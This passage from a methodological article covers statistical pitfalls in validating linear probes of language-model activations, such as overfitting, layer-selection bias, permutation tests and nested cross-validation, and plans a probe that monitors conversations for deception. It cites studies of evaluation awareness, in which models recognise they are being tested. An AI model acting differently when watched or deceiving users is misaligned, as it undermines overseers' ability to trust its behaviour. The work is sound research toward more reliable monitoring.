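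Stretching or shrinking the coordinates doesn't change which labellings are separable, so a perfect fit by chance is just as likely when most of the variance lies in a few directions. Discarding dimensions makes it less likely, because Cover's theorem then applies with the smaller number of dimensions. If we keep only the first ten principal components of the 231 replies, the chance that a hyperplane perfectly separates coin-flip labels is below one in $10^{50}$. The same calculation doesn't work for ten PLS components, because PLS uses the labels to choose them.

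### How the mean difference overfits

The mean difference has this problem too, even though it has no weights to tune. Each training example helps determine the average that it is then scored against, and this alone pulls the two classes apart.

Suppose $n$ activations have covariance $\Sigma$, and we assign half of them to each class at random. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each class mean has covariance $2\Sigma/n$, so their difference $m$ has covariance $4\Sigma/n$ and an average squared length of $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$.
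2. Scoring the training examples with $m$ gives a gap between the class averages of $m \cdot m$, which is about $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$.
3. The variance of the scores within a class is $m^\top\Sigma m$, which averages $4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n$.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

$$d' \approx \frac{4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}{\sqrt{4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}, \qquad D = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)},$$

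where $D$ is the effective dimension. With 200 examples, random labels produce the following training scores:

| Effective dimension | Separation $d'$ | Training AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.05 | above 0.999 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

The expected AUROC on new examples is 0.5 in every row, because the new examples were not used to compute the averages. The table also applies to the first PLS component, which is the mean difference. Adding later components fits the random labels even more closely.

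The effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, should be computed on centred activations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that without centring, the average activation dominates the result.

A single extreme coordinate can make the effective dimension $D$ very small. If one coordinate has a variance of one million and 4,095 others each have a variance of 1, $D$ is about 1.01. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would raise $D$ to 4,096 if the coordinates were uncorrelated. Standardising can therefore make a direction's training score far less trustworthy, even when it improves the direction, as it did for Martorell and Bianchi.

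A model can use many directions even when its activations have a low effective dimension. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measured an effective dimension of 1.4 at the final layer of GPT-2 small. Yet keeping only the 32 directions of greatest variance there raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, from 29.3 to 269.

### Data piling

The discriminant divides the gap between the class means by the variance within the classes. With few examples, it can make that variance exactly zero, so every example in a class gets the same score. Statisticians call this complete data piling. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017), such directions exist for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions when $d \ge n - 1$.

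Suppose we have three points in a plane, with (0, 0) and (2, 2) in class 1 and (3, 0) in class 0. The direction $(1, -1)$ gives both members of class 1 a score of 0 and the other point a score of 3. If we swap the labels of (2, 2) and (3, 0), the direction (0, 1) gives both members of class 1 a score of 0 and the other point a score of 2. However we split these points into two classes, some direction gives each class its own single score.

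The within-class deviations $h_i - \mu_{y_i}$ span at most $n - 2$ dimensions. Any direction perpendicular to all of them gives every example the same score as its class mean. Among these directions, the one that separates the class means most is the component of $\Delta\mu$ perpendicular to that span. Sadeghi and Becker show that the ridge discriminant $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$ approaches this direction as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

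With 200 randomly labelled examples and 4,096 independent coordinates of variance 1, the training scores fall into two piles about 8.8 apart, and all the scores within a pile are identical. A plot of these scores would look like the output of a perfect detector, but new examples from both classes scatter around the midpoint between the piles with a standard deviation of 1.

Software can hide the problem. Some code replaces the missing inverse of $\Sigma_W$ with a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions of zero variance. The resulting direction lies in the span of the deviations, so it is perpendicular to the piling direction. Two programs whose output is labelled an "unpenalised discriminant" can therefore return perpendicular directions.

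Piling happens with real labels as well as random ones, so it doesn't prove that a direction is bad. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes directions along which independent test data also pile up as the number of dimensions grows without limit. Distinguishing piling on real labels from piling on random ones requires new examples.

### The best of many layers

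Held-out data solve the problem for one direction chosen in advance. If the labels are random, the AUROC on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative test examples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}},$$

which is 0.058 with 50 examples in each class. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. A researcher who tests 32 independent layers and reports the best should therefore expect about 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62 when there is nothing to find. If a score far below 0.5 also counts as a success, with the direction's sign reversed, the figure is about 0.64.

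Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the output of the one before. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimated the number of effectively independent layers in 15 models from an earlier study and got values from 4.0 to 44.5. With 50 test examples per class, the best layer in these models would score about 0.56 to 0.63 by chance.

Testing on more examples shrinks the bias. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes at every second layer to recognise correct medical answers, tested them on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and reported the best layer. With that many test examples, the standard error is 0.041, so the best of 16 independent layers would average about 0.57 by chance.

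Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, searched 29 layers of a small Qwen model with 45 pairs of true and false statements. With the labels shuffled, the best layer's score averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of runs. The average is below the 0.62 that the formula gives for 29 independent layers, probably because neighbouring layers have similar scores.

Many papers still report the score of whichever layer does best on held-out data. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) acknowledges choosing its layer using the same scores it reports. The bias from this selection is small relative to an AUROC of 0.95, but it could account for all of the difference between chance and an AUROC near 0.62.

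### The permutation test

A permutation test measures this bias directly, without assuming how many layers are independent:

1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the final held-out score, $A_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Run the same procedure again, including standardisation, tuning of the penalty, choice of components and the scan over layers. Record the final score, $A_b$. If the real result is the score at the best layer, $A_b$ must be the score at the best layer for this shuffle.
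4. Repeat $B$ times and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : A_b \ge A_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that software that omits them understates p-values by about $1/B$ and can report an impossible value of zero. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) recommends reading that value as "no null draw reached the observed value" rather than as an estimate of the probability.

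Taking the maximum over layers inside each shuffle also removes the need to correct for multiple tests. A researcher who tests 32 layers separately and multiplies each p-value by 32 needs at least 639 shuffles before any layer can reach 0.05. With the maximum, 19 shuffles are enough in principle, although a few hundred give a steadier result. The activations don't change between shuffles, so the language model runs only once and only the probe has to be refitted.

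The shuffle should preserve any structure in the data unrelated to the concept. Vicidomini swaps the labels within each true-false pair. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes a protein model, shuffles within each protein so that each keeps its share of positive labels. It also uses the same shuffle at every layer. Separate shuffles would make the layers look independent, which would raise the highest chance score across layers and hide weak signals.

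Vicidomini's results show why a p-value has to be computed on the dataset being tested. On 250 pairs of mixed factual statements, the best layer scored only 0.638, but none of 200 shuffles scored as high. On the set of 45 pairs, the same score would not have been significant at the 5% level.

### What happens when a step stays fixed

Some researchers save time by shuffling the labels after fitting the direction. This is valid when the direction comes from a different dataset. *Unread or Unenforced?* tests such directions, so it keeps them fixed and shuffles only the evaluation labels. If the direction was fitted to the same examples, the scores already contain the overfitting that the test is meant to detect.

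*The Granularity Axis* (2026) ran both versions on a direction meant to order 75 social roles from small-scale to large-scale. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the direction stayed fixed and weaker when it was rebuilt for every shuffle.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) measured the error rates of two procedures for detecting whether a benchmark was in a model's training data. In simulations with no signal, resampling the items while keeping the probe fixed gave false positives up to 9% of the time. A permutation test that refitted the probe after each shuffle gave false positives 2% of the time. Braun's test on real models did not redo the correction for superficial differences between the two sets of texts after each shuffle. Its one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in that correction.

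### A probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied the full procedure to a very small dataset of 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and did something else, usually answering, in 58. He then tried to use the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask a clarifying question.

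With 8,192 coordinates, a probe would perfectly fit any labels on these 100 examples. He therefore scored the probe with five-fold cross-validation and chose the ridge penalty with a second, inner round of cross-validation. He repeated this procedure on 200 shuffles of the labels at each of 20 layers. With the real labels, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at the first layer and peaked at 0.866. At every layer tested from 16 onwards, it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

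He tested each layer separately, and a p-value of 1/201 would not be significant after multiplying by 20. Recording the best layer in each shuffle would have avoided this problem. It hardly affects the conclusion, though, because the peak is about seven standard errors above chance and 16 layers in a row gave the same result. A hundred examples can be enough to establish a strong signal, even with 80 times as many coordinates.

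### Random directions

Another common control scores the same test examples along random directions. This shows whether the fitted direction separates the classes better than an arbitrary one would, whereas a permutation test tests whether the activations are related to the labels at all.

An arbitrary direction can separate two classes quite well. Let the class means differ by $\delta$. A random unit vector typically picks up $\|\delta\|/\sqrt{d}$ of that difference, and the scores along it have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d}$. The $\sqrt{d}$ cancels, which leaves

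$$d' \approx \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}}.$$

If the classes differ by one standard deviation in only one of 4,096 equal-variance coordinates, $d'$ is 1/64 and the AUROC is 0.504. If they differ in many coordinates, $d'$ can be much larger. Noël derives this formula and applies it to test prompts versus ordinary user requests. It predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 for a random direction whose sign is chosen to give the higher AUROC, and he observed 0.599.

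The problem is extreme in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026). Yen asked a Qwen model to split biographies, each with one altered year, into separate claims. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on a different dataset could distinguish 108 claims in which the model restored the true year from 62 in which it copied the altered one. At the last layer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, but the middle 95% of random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Sampling error alone would give a range of only about 0.41 to 0.59.

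The label permutation test gave the smallest p-value that 2,000 shuffles allow, 0.0005, even though random directions did as well as the probe at most layers. Both results are correct because the two kinds of claim differ so broadly in the activations that one can learn little about the probe from a good score. After correction for 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer.

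Low effective dimension probably explains much of the spread, although Yen did not test this. If one component carries nearly all the variance, projecting onto any random direction gives essentially that component, with its sign either kept or flipped. If that component separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.9, random directions score either 0.9 or 0.1. The scores spread even wider when Yen drew the random directions with the same covariance as the claims' activations, which is consistent with this explanation. A low effective dimension therefore limits how far the mean difference overfits its training data, but makes it easier for an arbitrary direction to score well on new data.

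The average AUROC of random directions is always close to 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs sum to 1. The average is therefore uninformative, and the spread matters instead. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports 0.814 for its probe on 120 test items, against 0.476 ± 0.102 for ten random directions at the same layer. The probe is 3.3 standard deviations above that average, but it was the best across all layers, and ten random directions can't give a p-value below 1/11.

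Random directions are also a useful baseline for other measures. Heidari and colleagues correlated their evaluation-awareness scores with a judge model's rating of whether each reply mentioned being tested. In one model, the highest correlation at any layer was 0.188, compared with 0.134 for a random direction at its best layer. In four of the six models, the random direction's highest correlation exceeded the real direction's.

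### Which random directions to use

*SteerCheck* (2026) compares three ways to draw random directions:

- **Isotropic** directions are equally likely to point anywhere in the space.
- **Principal-component** directions are random mixtures of the first eight components.
- **Sign-randomised** directions average the differences within contrast pairs after reversing a random half or so of them.

The choice of random directions can decide whether a result is significant. Yen's last layer was significant against isotropic directions (adjusted p = 0.02 to 0.03) but not against directions drawn with the same covariance as the claims' activations (p = 0.15 to 0.19).

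For a mean difference, random directions matched to the activations' covariance are a fairer baseline than isotropic ones. As calculated earlier, the mean difference under random labels has covariance $4\Sigma/n$, so meaningless labels tend to produce directions along which activations already vary a lot. Isotropic directions rarely align with these high-variance directions, which makes them too weak a baseline.

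Sign-randomised directions match the method even more closely, but they can retain the concept. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, reversing some of the signs changes only the length and perhaps the sign of the average, so the "random" direction is still the real one. Researchers can check for this by computing the cosine between a single pair's difference and the full average. In one set of prompts that Noël wrote, the cosine was 0.99, which would make the control useless. In a published set that he reanalysed, it was 0.14, so the control was reasonable.

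### Control tasks

In a control task, a probe is trained on random labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the idea in 2019 and defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. A probe with low selectivity may score well on the real task because of its own flexibility.

Noël adapted the idea to mean differences, which are computed without training. He took a published direction for evaluation awareness, built from 204 pairs of texts, and recomputed it with randomly reversed signs. He tested both versions on the real test labels and scored each by the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two prompt formats, the randomized directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the published score was 0.190, while the randomized directions averaged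 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

He also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the control scores. This is better than reporting selectivity alone, because a gap of 0.05 is convincing if the control scores vary by 0.01 but not if they vary by 0.05. Three of the four models exceeded their control by two standard deviations in one prompt format, but none did so in both.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) keeps the labels and replaces the activations with random vectors. This shows what a probe can achieve from the label frequencies alone. But it is a poor guide to overfitting, because vectors with independent coordinates have an effective dimension near $d$, while activations usually have a far lower one.

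### Real differences that are not the concept

All these tests check whether a fit could be due to chance. A permutation test rejects the hypothesis that labels and activations are unrelated, and it will do so for any consistent difference between the classes, including length, format or topic. Collecting more examples makes an irrelevant difference more statistically significant.

The test prompts in Noël's study were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the ordinary prompts were real user requests. A classifier given only which words appeared in each prompt separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels. "Choice" and "would" predicted a test prompt, while "write" and "message" predicted a user request. A direction that tracked multiple-choice format would pass every permutation test on these data without representing awareness of being tested.

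To address this concern, Jalal-Kamali trained the same probe on the activations of a second model, a 1-billion-parameter Llama that had not written any of the replies. This probe predicted the large model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and any competent model represents that. The probe on the large model's activations scored 14 points higher, and that gap can't come from ambiguity that the small model represents equally well, though he acknowledges that the large model may just represent the same prompts in more detail.

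A shuffle can also rule out a specific alternative explanation, such as prompt length. *Unread or Unenforced?* exchanges labels only between prompts of similar length, so the shuffled data keep the original relationship between length and class. A probe that uses only length then scores about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, so it fails the test. The same approach works for other differences, such as topic or source, but only if the researcher has thought of them and measured them.

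## Validation practice from chemometrics

Chemometrics uses statistics to extract information from chemical measurements. Chemists were fitting models with more variables than samples decades before anyone probed a language model, and they have documented many ways such models can give misleading results. Most of their remedies also work for probes, although chemists usually have more reliable labels.

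### Spectra and activations

A spectrometer records how strongly a sample absorbs or scatters light at hundreds or thousands of wavelengths. Each substance affects many wavelengths at once, so the variables are strongly correlated. Metabolite profiles, which list the amounts of small molecules in blood or urine, also have many correlated variables. According to *Urinary metabolomics profile in children with ureteropelvic junction obstruction*, a typical study has tens to hundreds of samples and thousands to tens of thousands of variables. The 231 role-play replies, with 4,096 coordinates each, fall within those ranges.

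In what chemometricians call a grouped split, examples that share an origin stay together, so a model can't succeed by recognising a near-duplicate. A good example is *Observation-Specific Uncertainty Modeling for Latent-Variable Regression in High-Dimensional Analytical Data* (Eskildsen, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which uses PLS to estimate the concentration of fructose in water that also contains sucrose. The team prepared 37 mixtures, filled 32 small wells with each, and recorded three spectra per well. The three spectra from a well are nearly identical, so the team always kept them in the same part of the data. To choose the number of components, they left out all the spectra of one mixture at a time.

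The final test had two parts. One used new wells of the 25 mixtures the model had been fitted on, and the other used 12 mixtures that were not used in fitting. The second part is harder and more closely resembles testing on a deception scenario that is missing from the training data.

### Plots that separate random labels

Papers that use PLS discriminant analysis often plot each sample's scores on the first two components, with one colour per class. Two separate clouds look like strong evidence of a difference. In Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, the clouds separate even when the labels are random. The researchers drew uniform random data, assigned the labels at random and reduced the ratio of samples to variables in four steps. The last column below applies the earlier formula for the mean difference, $d' \approx 2\sqrt{D/n}$, to these ratios:

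| Samples to variables | Cross-validated error | Expected separation on the training data, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| 1:2 | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| 1:20 | 0.50 | 8.9 |
| 1:200 | 0.48 | 28 |

The plots looked better at every step, but the error on held-out samples stayed at chance. The role-play data have a ratio of about 1:18.

Score plots of the training data also exaggerate real differences. In *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, Bevilacqua and Bro (2020) simulated 2,000 samples with 360 variables, ten of which carried information about the class. They fitted a model to 40 samples and tested it on the other 1,960. The two classes separated perfectly in the training plot but overlapped heavily in the test plot. Orthogonal PLS, which gathers everything related to the label into one component, made the separation in the training plot look even cleaner but did not predict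 any better.

The same pattern appeared in blood samples from 838 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within five years. With 240 training samples, orthogonal PLS separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the separation disappeared in the test set. The original analysis used a much larger training set and did not overfit.

Bevilacqua and Bro's remedy is to plot cross-validated scores, computing each sample's score with a model fitted without that sample. The components can rotate or change sign between fits, so Bevilacqua and Bro first rotate each model to match the one fitted on all the data. A probe doesn't need this rotation because it has a single direction and the labels determine its sign. A histogram of probe scores should use held-out examples.

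### Q-squared and its thresholds

The usual summary of a PLS model's predictions is

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for example $i$ from a model fitted without it. The same formula applied to the training predictions gives $R^2$. A $Q^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average label, and a negative value means worse than that. When $R^2$ is far above $Q^2$, the model has overfitted. Bevilacqua and Bro suggest that journals reject training score plots unless the two are of similar size.

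Researchers often treat a particular value as a pass mark. *PLS/OPLS models in metabolomics* (2015) gives 0.5 as the generally accepted threshold, but adds that the right threshold depends strongly on the application. *Pharmacometabolomics study identifies circulating spermidine and tryptophan as potential biomarkers* uses 0.4.

Neither value works for class labels in general, because $Q^2$ depends on how common each class is. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed in each class, with means two standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is 0.92 whatever the class balance. With enough data to fit the regression accurately, its $Q^2$ is $\pi(1-\pi)d'^2/(1+\pi(1-\pi)d'^2)$, where $\pi$ is the share of deceptive replies:

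| Share of deceptive replies | AUROC | $Q^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.04 |

$Q^2$ also penalises confident correct answers. A prediction of 2 for a deceptive reply labelled 1 is penalised as much as a prediction of 0. $Q^2$ can also be mediocre when the ranking is perfect: if two deceptive replies receive predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 and two honest ones 0.3 and 0.1, the AUROC is 1 but $Q^2$ is only 0.5. AUROC is therefore the better measure for a probe that ranks replies. Both measures should be compared with their values under shuffled labels, since chance results vary with the size and shape of the dataset.

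A negative $Q^2$ is a clear warning, but researchers don't always heed it. *Co-trimoxazole-induced reproductive toxicity and placental-barrier disruption* fitted PLS discriminant analysis to gene activity with a sample size of four. Two components explained 94% of the variation in the training labels, but $Q^2$ was negative. The paper acknowledges that the model can't classify new samples, but still uses it to select genes for further study. This is hard to defend, because it ranks the genes by the same weights that produced the failed predictions.

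### Selecting variables before the split

A common mistake is to select the most promising variables using all the data and cross-validate afterwards. When Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did this in simulations, they got false positives nearly every time. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that this mistake can produce error rates of zero even when the labels are randomly assigned.

With 20 examples and 1,000 unrelated variables, the highest correlation between a variable and the labels is typically about 0.7. That correlation was computed from all 20 examples, so it will still be there when some of them are held out. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, ran this case with PLS. Selecting variables before cross-validation gave a fairly good $Q^2$, even though he cross-validated the rest of the procedure correctly. When he moved the selection inside the cross-validation,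 the apparent signal vanished.

Using all the labels to choose a probe's layer or token position is the same mistake.

### Reporting the tuning score

A subtler mistake is to try many settings and report the lowest cross-validated error as the expected performance. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) measured how far this error falls below the true error on simulated gene data. Each dataset had 40 samples and 6,000 variables, with no difference between the classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. For the first type, it was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

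The cause is the same as when a researcher reports the best of many layers. *Applications of Machine Learning in Human Microbiome Studies* says that an AUROC of 0.7 found this way is not uncommon in small or imbalanced datasets when the true value is 0.5.

*Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* notes that model selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models. A mean difference at a layer fixed in advance has nothing to tune, so there is no selection bias to correct and ordinary cross-validation is enough.

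### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates choosing a model from assessing it. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea to the statistician Mervyn Stone. The procedure has two loops:

1. Divide the examples into, say, five outer parts, keeping related examples together.
2. Set one outer part aside as the test set.
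3. Divide the remaining examples into inner parts. For every combination of settings, fit the probe on all but one inner part, score it on that part, and repeat until each inner part has served once.
4. Choose the settings with the best average inner score.
5. Refit the probe with those settings on all the examples outside the test set.
6. Score the test set once.
7. Return to the second step with the next outer part, and average the five test scores at the end.

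Every step that learns from the data, including centring and scaling, has to happen again within each loop.

When Varma and Simon applied this to the first classifier, the average error estimate rose from 37.8% to 54.2%, much closer to the true 50%. The remaining excess probably comes from leaving out one sample at a time. Removing a sample from a balanced dataset leaves its class in the minority, 19 to 20, which tilts the prediction towards the wrong class. Camacho describes such opposite imbalances between training and held-out samples as a general problem with random splits of small datasets. Keeping the class proportions equal in every part largely avoids this problem. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to fitting on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the cause, because the true error is 50% at any sample size when the classes don't differ.

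The result also depends on how the examples are randomly split. Repeated nested cross-validation repeats the whole procedure with new random partitions and averages the results. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repeats as accepted practice for ordinary cross-validation, and the same number is reasonable here. The spread across repeats shows how much the partition matters, but it understates the total uncertainty because every repeat uses the same examples.

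The chosen layer may differ across the five outer rounds, and each round will produce a different direction. This is acceptable because the score describes the procedure rather than any one direction. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains this point for ordinary cross-validation. To get a direction for use, a researcher runs the inner loop once on all the examples and refits with the chosen settings. If the layers chosen in the outer rounds were 13, 14, 14, 15 and 29, however, the choice of layer is unstable and the researcher should report this.

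### Camacho's five rules

Camacho condenses this experience into five rules that do not depend on the type of model.

**The data used to test a model must be independent of the data used to build it.** Building includes both fitting weights and choosing settings, and the data used for these two steps need not be independent of each other.

**The test should match the real use.** A model meant to work in any laboratory needs test samples from another laboratory. If a process changes over time, the test data should come from as long after the training data as the model will run without an update. Splitting one dataset can't meet either requirement, because it only protects against mistakes made after the split. For example, if one prompt to GPT-4o generated all the replies in a dataset, every part of the split shares whatever patterns that prompt produced. External validation addresses this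 by testing the finished model on separately collected data.

The same rule applies to preprocessing. Dividing an activation by its own length uses only that activation, so it is allowed on test data. Subtracting an average over many activations is allowed only if the average is computed from the training data.

**The criterion should reflect how much each type of error matters.** Camacho simulated a classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases. With 30% positives, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. With 1% positives, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.89 because each test set had only about ten positives. The classifier also made 112 to 135 errors in that setting, whereas labelling every case negative would make about ten. Counting each missed positive as 100 errors made the classifier the better option and favoured a lower threshold. Experts on the application have to supply such weights, because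 the data don't contain them.

**Reporting relevant baselines.** Camacho fitted PLS to 20 samples whose labels had no relation to the ten variables. The cross-validated error was lowest for a model with no components, which always predicts the average. Among models with at least one component, the error was lowest at two, which could look like a finding if the baseline were left out. He also recommends running the whole procedure on random or shuffled data, since a good score there shows that there is a leak.

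**Statistical and practical significance both matter.** In another simulation, Camacho compared four versions of PLS over ten repeats of nested cross-validation. Plain PLS ranked worst in the first repeat but best in the ninth. Over all ten repeats, the two best versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). Plain PLS took 1.3 seconds, while the others took 17 to 26 seconds, so it could still be the practical choice. He adds that improving accuracy beyond the error rate of the labels has little value.

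Camacho then applies his rules to a scheme from metabolomics that combines nested cross-validation with permutation tests. The scheme satisfies the first rule and provides a good baseline. But it does not measure how well a model performs on data from new laboratories or instruments, and its random splits make it unsuitable for repeated measurements. Most probe studies that use the same combination have both limitations.

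### The same practices for probes

| Practice in chemometrics | Equivalent for probes |
|---|---|
| Keep repeated measurements of a sample in one part | Keep paraphrases, contrast pairs and all replies to one scenario in one part |
| Compute averages and scales, and select variables, on training samples only | Do the same for activations, and choose the layer, tokens and components there too |
| Test on a new instrument, laboratory or batch | Test on a new prompt template, dataset or model version |
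| Test on samples collected later | Test on conversations collected after training |
| Use a criterion suited to rare events | Report recall (the share of deceptive replies caught) at a low false-alarm rate |
| Compare with a model that has no components, and with random data | Compare with a constant prediction, shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the text |
| Plot cross-validated scores | Plot held-out probe scores |
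| Show the spread over repeats | Also show the uncertainty from resampling whole scenarios |

A new model version usually requires refitting the probe, because its activations may have changed. Validation then tests whether the same fitting procedure works again with the same number of examples.

### A plan for 300 examples

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that monitors ordinary conversations for deception. The researcher has 300 replies, five from each of 60 scenarios. Of these, 150 are deceptive, with two or three in each scenario.

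Splitting the replies at random would be a serious mistake. With five parts, each of a reply's four siblings has about an 80% chance of landing in the training data, so 99.8% of test replies would have at least one sibling there. The siblings also reduce the effective sample size. If the probe's correctness on two replies to the same scenario has a correlation of 0.5, 300 replies give an accuracy estimate about as precise as one from $300/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 100$ independent replies.

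A reasonable plan has these steps:

1. **Fix the choices in advance.** Write down the candidates, such as eight layers and one to five PLS components, which makes 40 combinations. AUROC is the criterion for tuning, and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is the criterion for the final monitor.
2. **Split by scenario.** Each of the five outer parts has 12 scenarios and 60 replies. The other 48 scenarios form four inner parts of 12, so each inner fit uses 180 replies.
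3. **Run the nested cross-validation.** Each outer round needs 4 × 40 inner fits and one refit, for a total of 805. Ten repeats take 8,050, all on the same stored activations.
4. **Compute AUROC separately in each outer part, then average.** The five probes may use different layers and scales, so pooling their raw scores would distort the ranking.
5. **Run the baselines.** These include the mean difference, reply length and a classifier that sees only the words. For the permutation test, shuffle labels within scenarios and repeat one complete nested run 200 times, which takes 161,000 small fits. Compare the results with a single run on the real labels, not with the average of ten.
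6. **Fit the final probe.** Choose the settings by cross-validation on all 60 scenarios, refit and freeze the direction.
7. **Test it once on external data.** These should include deceptive and honest replies from another source, as well as ordinary conversations.

The researcher should estimate uncertainty from the variation across the 60 scenarios, not across the 300 replies. The replies in each scenario form six pairs of one deceptive and one honest reply, so the researcher can compute the share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly. If this share averages 0.80 across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.03$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.86. The true interval is somewhat wider because the probes share training data. A difference of two percentage points between methods could easily be due to chance, although comparing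 the methods scenario by scenario gives a more sensitive test.

The 150 honest replies are too few for the final criterion, since 1% of them is only one or two replies. With 10,000 ordinary conversations, the researcher could use half to set the threshold and the other half to check it. The second half should then produce about 50 false alarms, and the measured rate would typically be within 0.2 percentage points of 1%. Recall is harder to measure. If the external data contain 100 independent deceptive replies and the probe catches 40, the standard error is about five percentage points.

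Suppose the nested AUROC is 0.90 and the external AUROC is 0.65. The nested figure is still correct for new scenarios of the same kind, but the external figure is the relevant one for a monitor. If the researcher responds by changing the layer and testing again, the external data becomes tuning data, and the researcher needs another untouched set.

### Labels that nobody can weigh

Eskildsen and colleagues knew how much fructose each well contained because they had prepared the mixtures. Researchers can't prepare a reply with a known amount of deception, so they usually take the label from an instruction or a judge model, and either source can give a label that doesn't match what the model was doing.

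Random label errors lower the measured score. With balanced classes and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flipped, a probe with a true AUROC of $A$ has a measured AUROC of $0.5 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(A - 0.5)$, so a perfect probe scores 0.90 at 10% errors. Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can raise the score. If a judge tends to label evasive but honest replies as deceptive, a probe can learn evasiveness and do well in every part of the split. Grouping, nesting and an external dataset labelled by the same judge can't reveal this. Detecting it requires a second source of labels for at least some of the test replies, such as careful human review or evidence of what the model believed.

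Chemists can also control what varies alongside the label. Eskildsen and colleagues used every combination of five fructose levels and five sucrose levels, so neither concentration predicted the other. A researcher studying activations can pair both honest and deceptive replies with each topic and template, but length, tone and confidence are harder to control.

Sucrose interfered with the fructose predictions even under the balanced design. At low fructose levels, the PLS model underestimated fructose when sucrose was high and overestimated it when sucrose was low. At high fructose levels, the pattern reversed. An average error would hide these patterns, so probe scores should also be broken down by conversation topic, length and type.

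Definitions of deception vary between datasets, whereas fructose is the same molecule in every laboratory. When a deception probe fails on a new dataset, the researcher therefore first has to check whether the label refers to the same behaviour in both datasets, which a chemist doesn't have to do when a model fails on a new instrument.

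## How the methods compare on deception and harmfulness

On new examples from the same dataset, the mean difference often does nearly as well as a fitted probe, though for some concepts it does much worse. On a different kind of deception from the one in the training data, all the methods can fail at once, and the choice of training data seems to matter more than the choice of method.

### AxBench: 500 concepts, 144 examples each

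In the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues tested detection of 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, at two layers of each. Every concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, which is about the size of a small deception dataset. The roughly 72 test texts per concept included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The average AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
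|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
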